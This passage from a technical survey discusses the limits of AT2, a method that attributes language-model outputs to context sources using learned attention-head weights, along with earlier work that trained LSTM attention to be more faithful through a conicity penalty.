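Two choices limit what the highlighted images show. Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients only on examples that the model answered correctly, although people may most want an explanation when the model is wrong. They also used DINOv3's attention to divide each region's score among smaller patches, so the fine detail within a region reflects what DINOv3 attended to, not what the model being explained used.

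### What learned head weights leave out

AT2's training and its main test both block attention to a random half of the sources. A high LDS therefore shows that the coefficients work on new texts under this kind of masking, but not that they would predict the effects of deleting words or replacing them with other text. This is worth checking, because Basu and Chakraborty found that changing the replacement rule sometimes reversed the conclusion about attention. Removing the top five sources is a somewhat different test because it leaves most of the context in place, but it usually still favours methods trained on masking.

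The learned coefficients are specific to each model. Phi-3.5-mini's large coefficients are mostly in its middle layers, while those of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B are spread throughout the network. The coefficients have to be learned again for a new model, and probably also for a model that has been substantially retrained.

AT2 also can't represent how sources depend on each other, so it handles redundant words poorly, as other linear surrogates do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that more accurate scores may need information beyond attention, which would take more computation.

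They also describe a problem with AT2 that gradients don't have. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 as the next word. The model computes its attention weights before choosing either word, so AT2 gives the same scores whichever word the model writes. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" differ, so they can point to different evidence for each word.

The selected heads may predict the effects of masking without causing them. Each masking hides a token from every head at once, so the training data don't directly show which head was responsible for the effect. A head could get a high coefficient because it attends to the same words as another head that actually uses them. This concern is realistic because Maiorca and colleagues found that transformers' attention also matched token influence in models without attention.

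To test a head's role, researchers have to intervene on it. They could block only its attention to the top-ranked tokens and measure the change in the output, as Geva and colleagues did for groups of layers. If the output doesn't change, the head may still be a good indicator of which tokens matter, but it isn't necessary for the prediction.

### Training models for more faithful attention

An older approach was to change the model so that its attention weights mattered more. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, worked with LSTMs that had a single attention layer. They found that the encoder's vectors at different positions were very similar, so the weighted average hardly changed when they shuffled the weights. They measured this similarity as

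$$\mathrm{conicity}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos(h_t,\bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the plain average of the vectors $h_t$. A value near 1 means that they all point in nearly the same direction.

One of their remedies added a conicity penalty to the training objective, and another changed the LSTM itself to keep the vectors apart. Attention in the resulting models agreed better with gradients, and people found it more convincing as an explanation. Like training on masked text, these remedies can't explain a model already in use. Transformers also have many attention layers and residual connections, so making one layer's vectors more distinct would not be enough to make its attention weights faithful.
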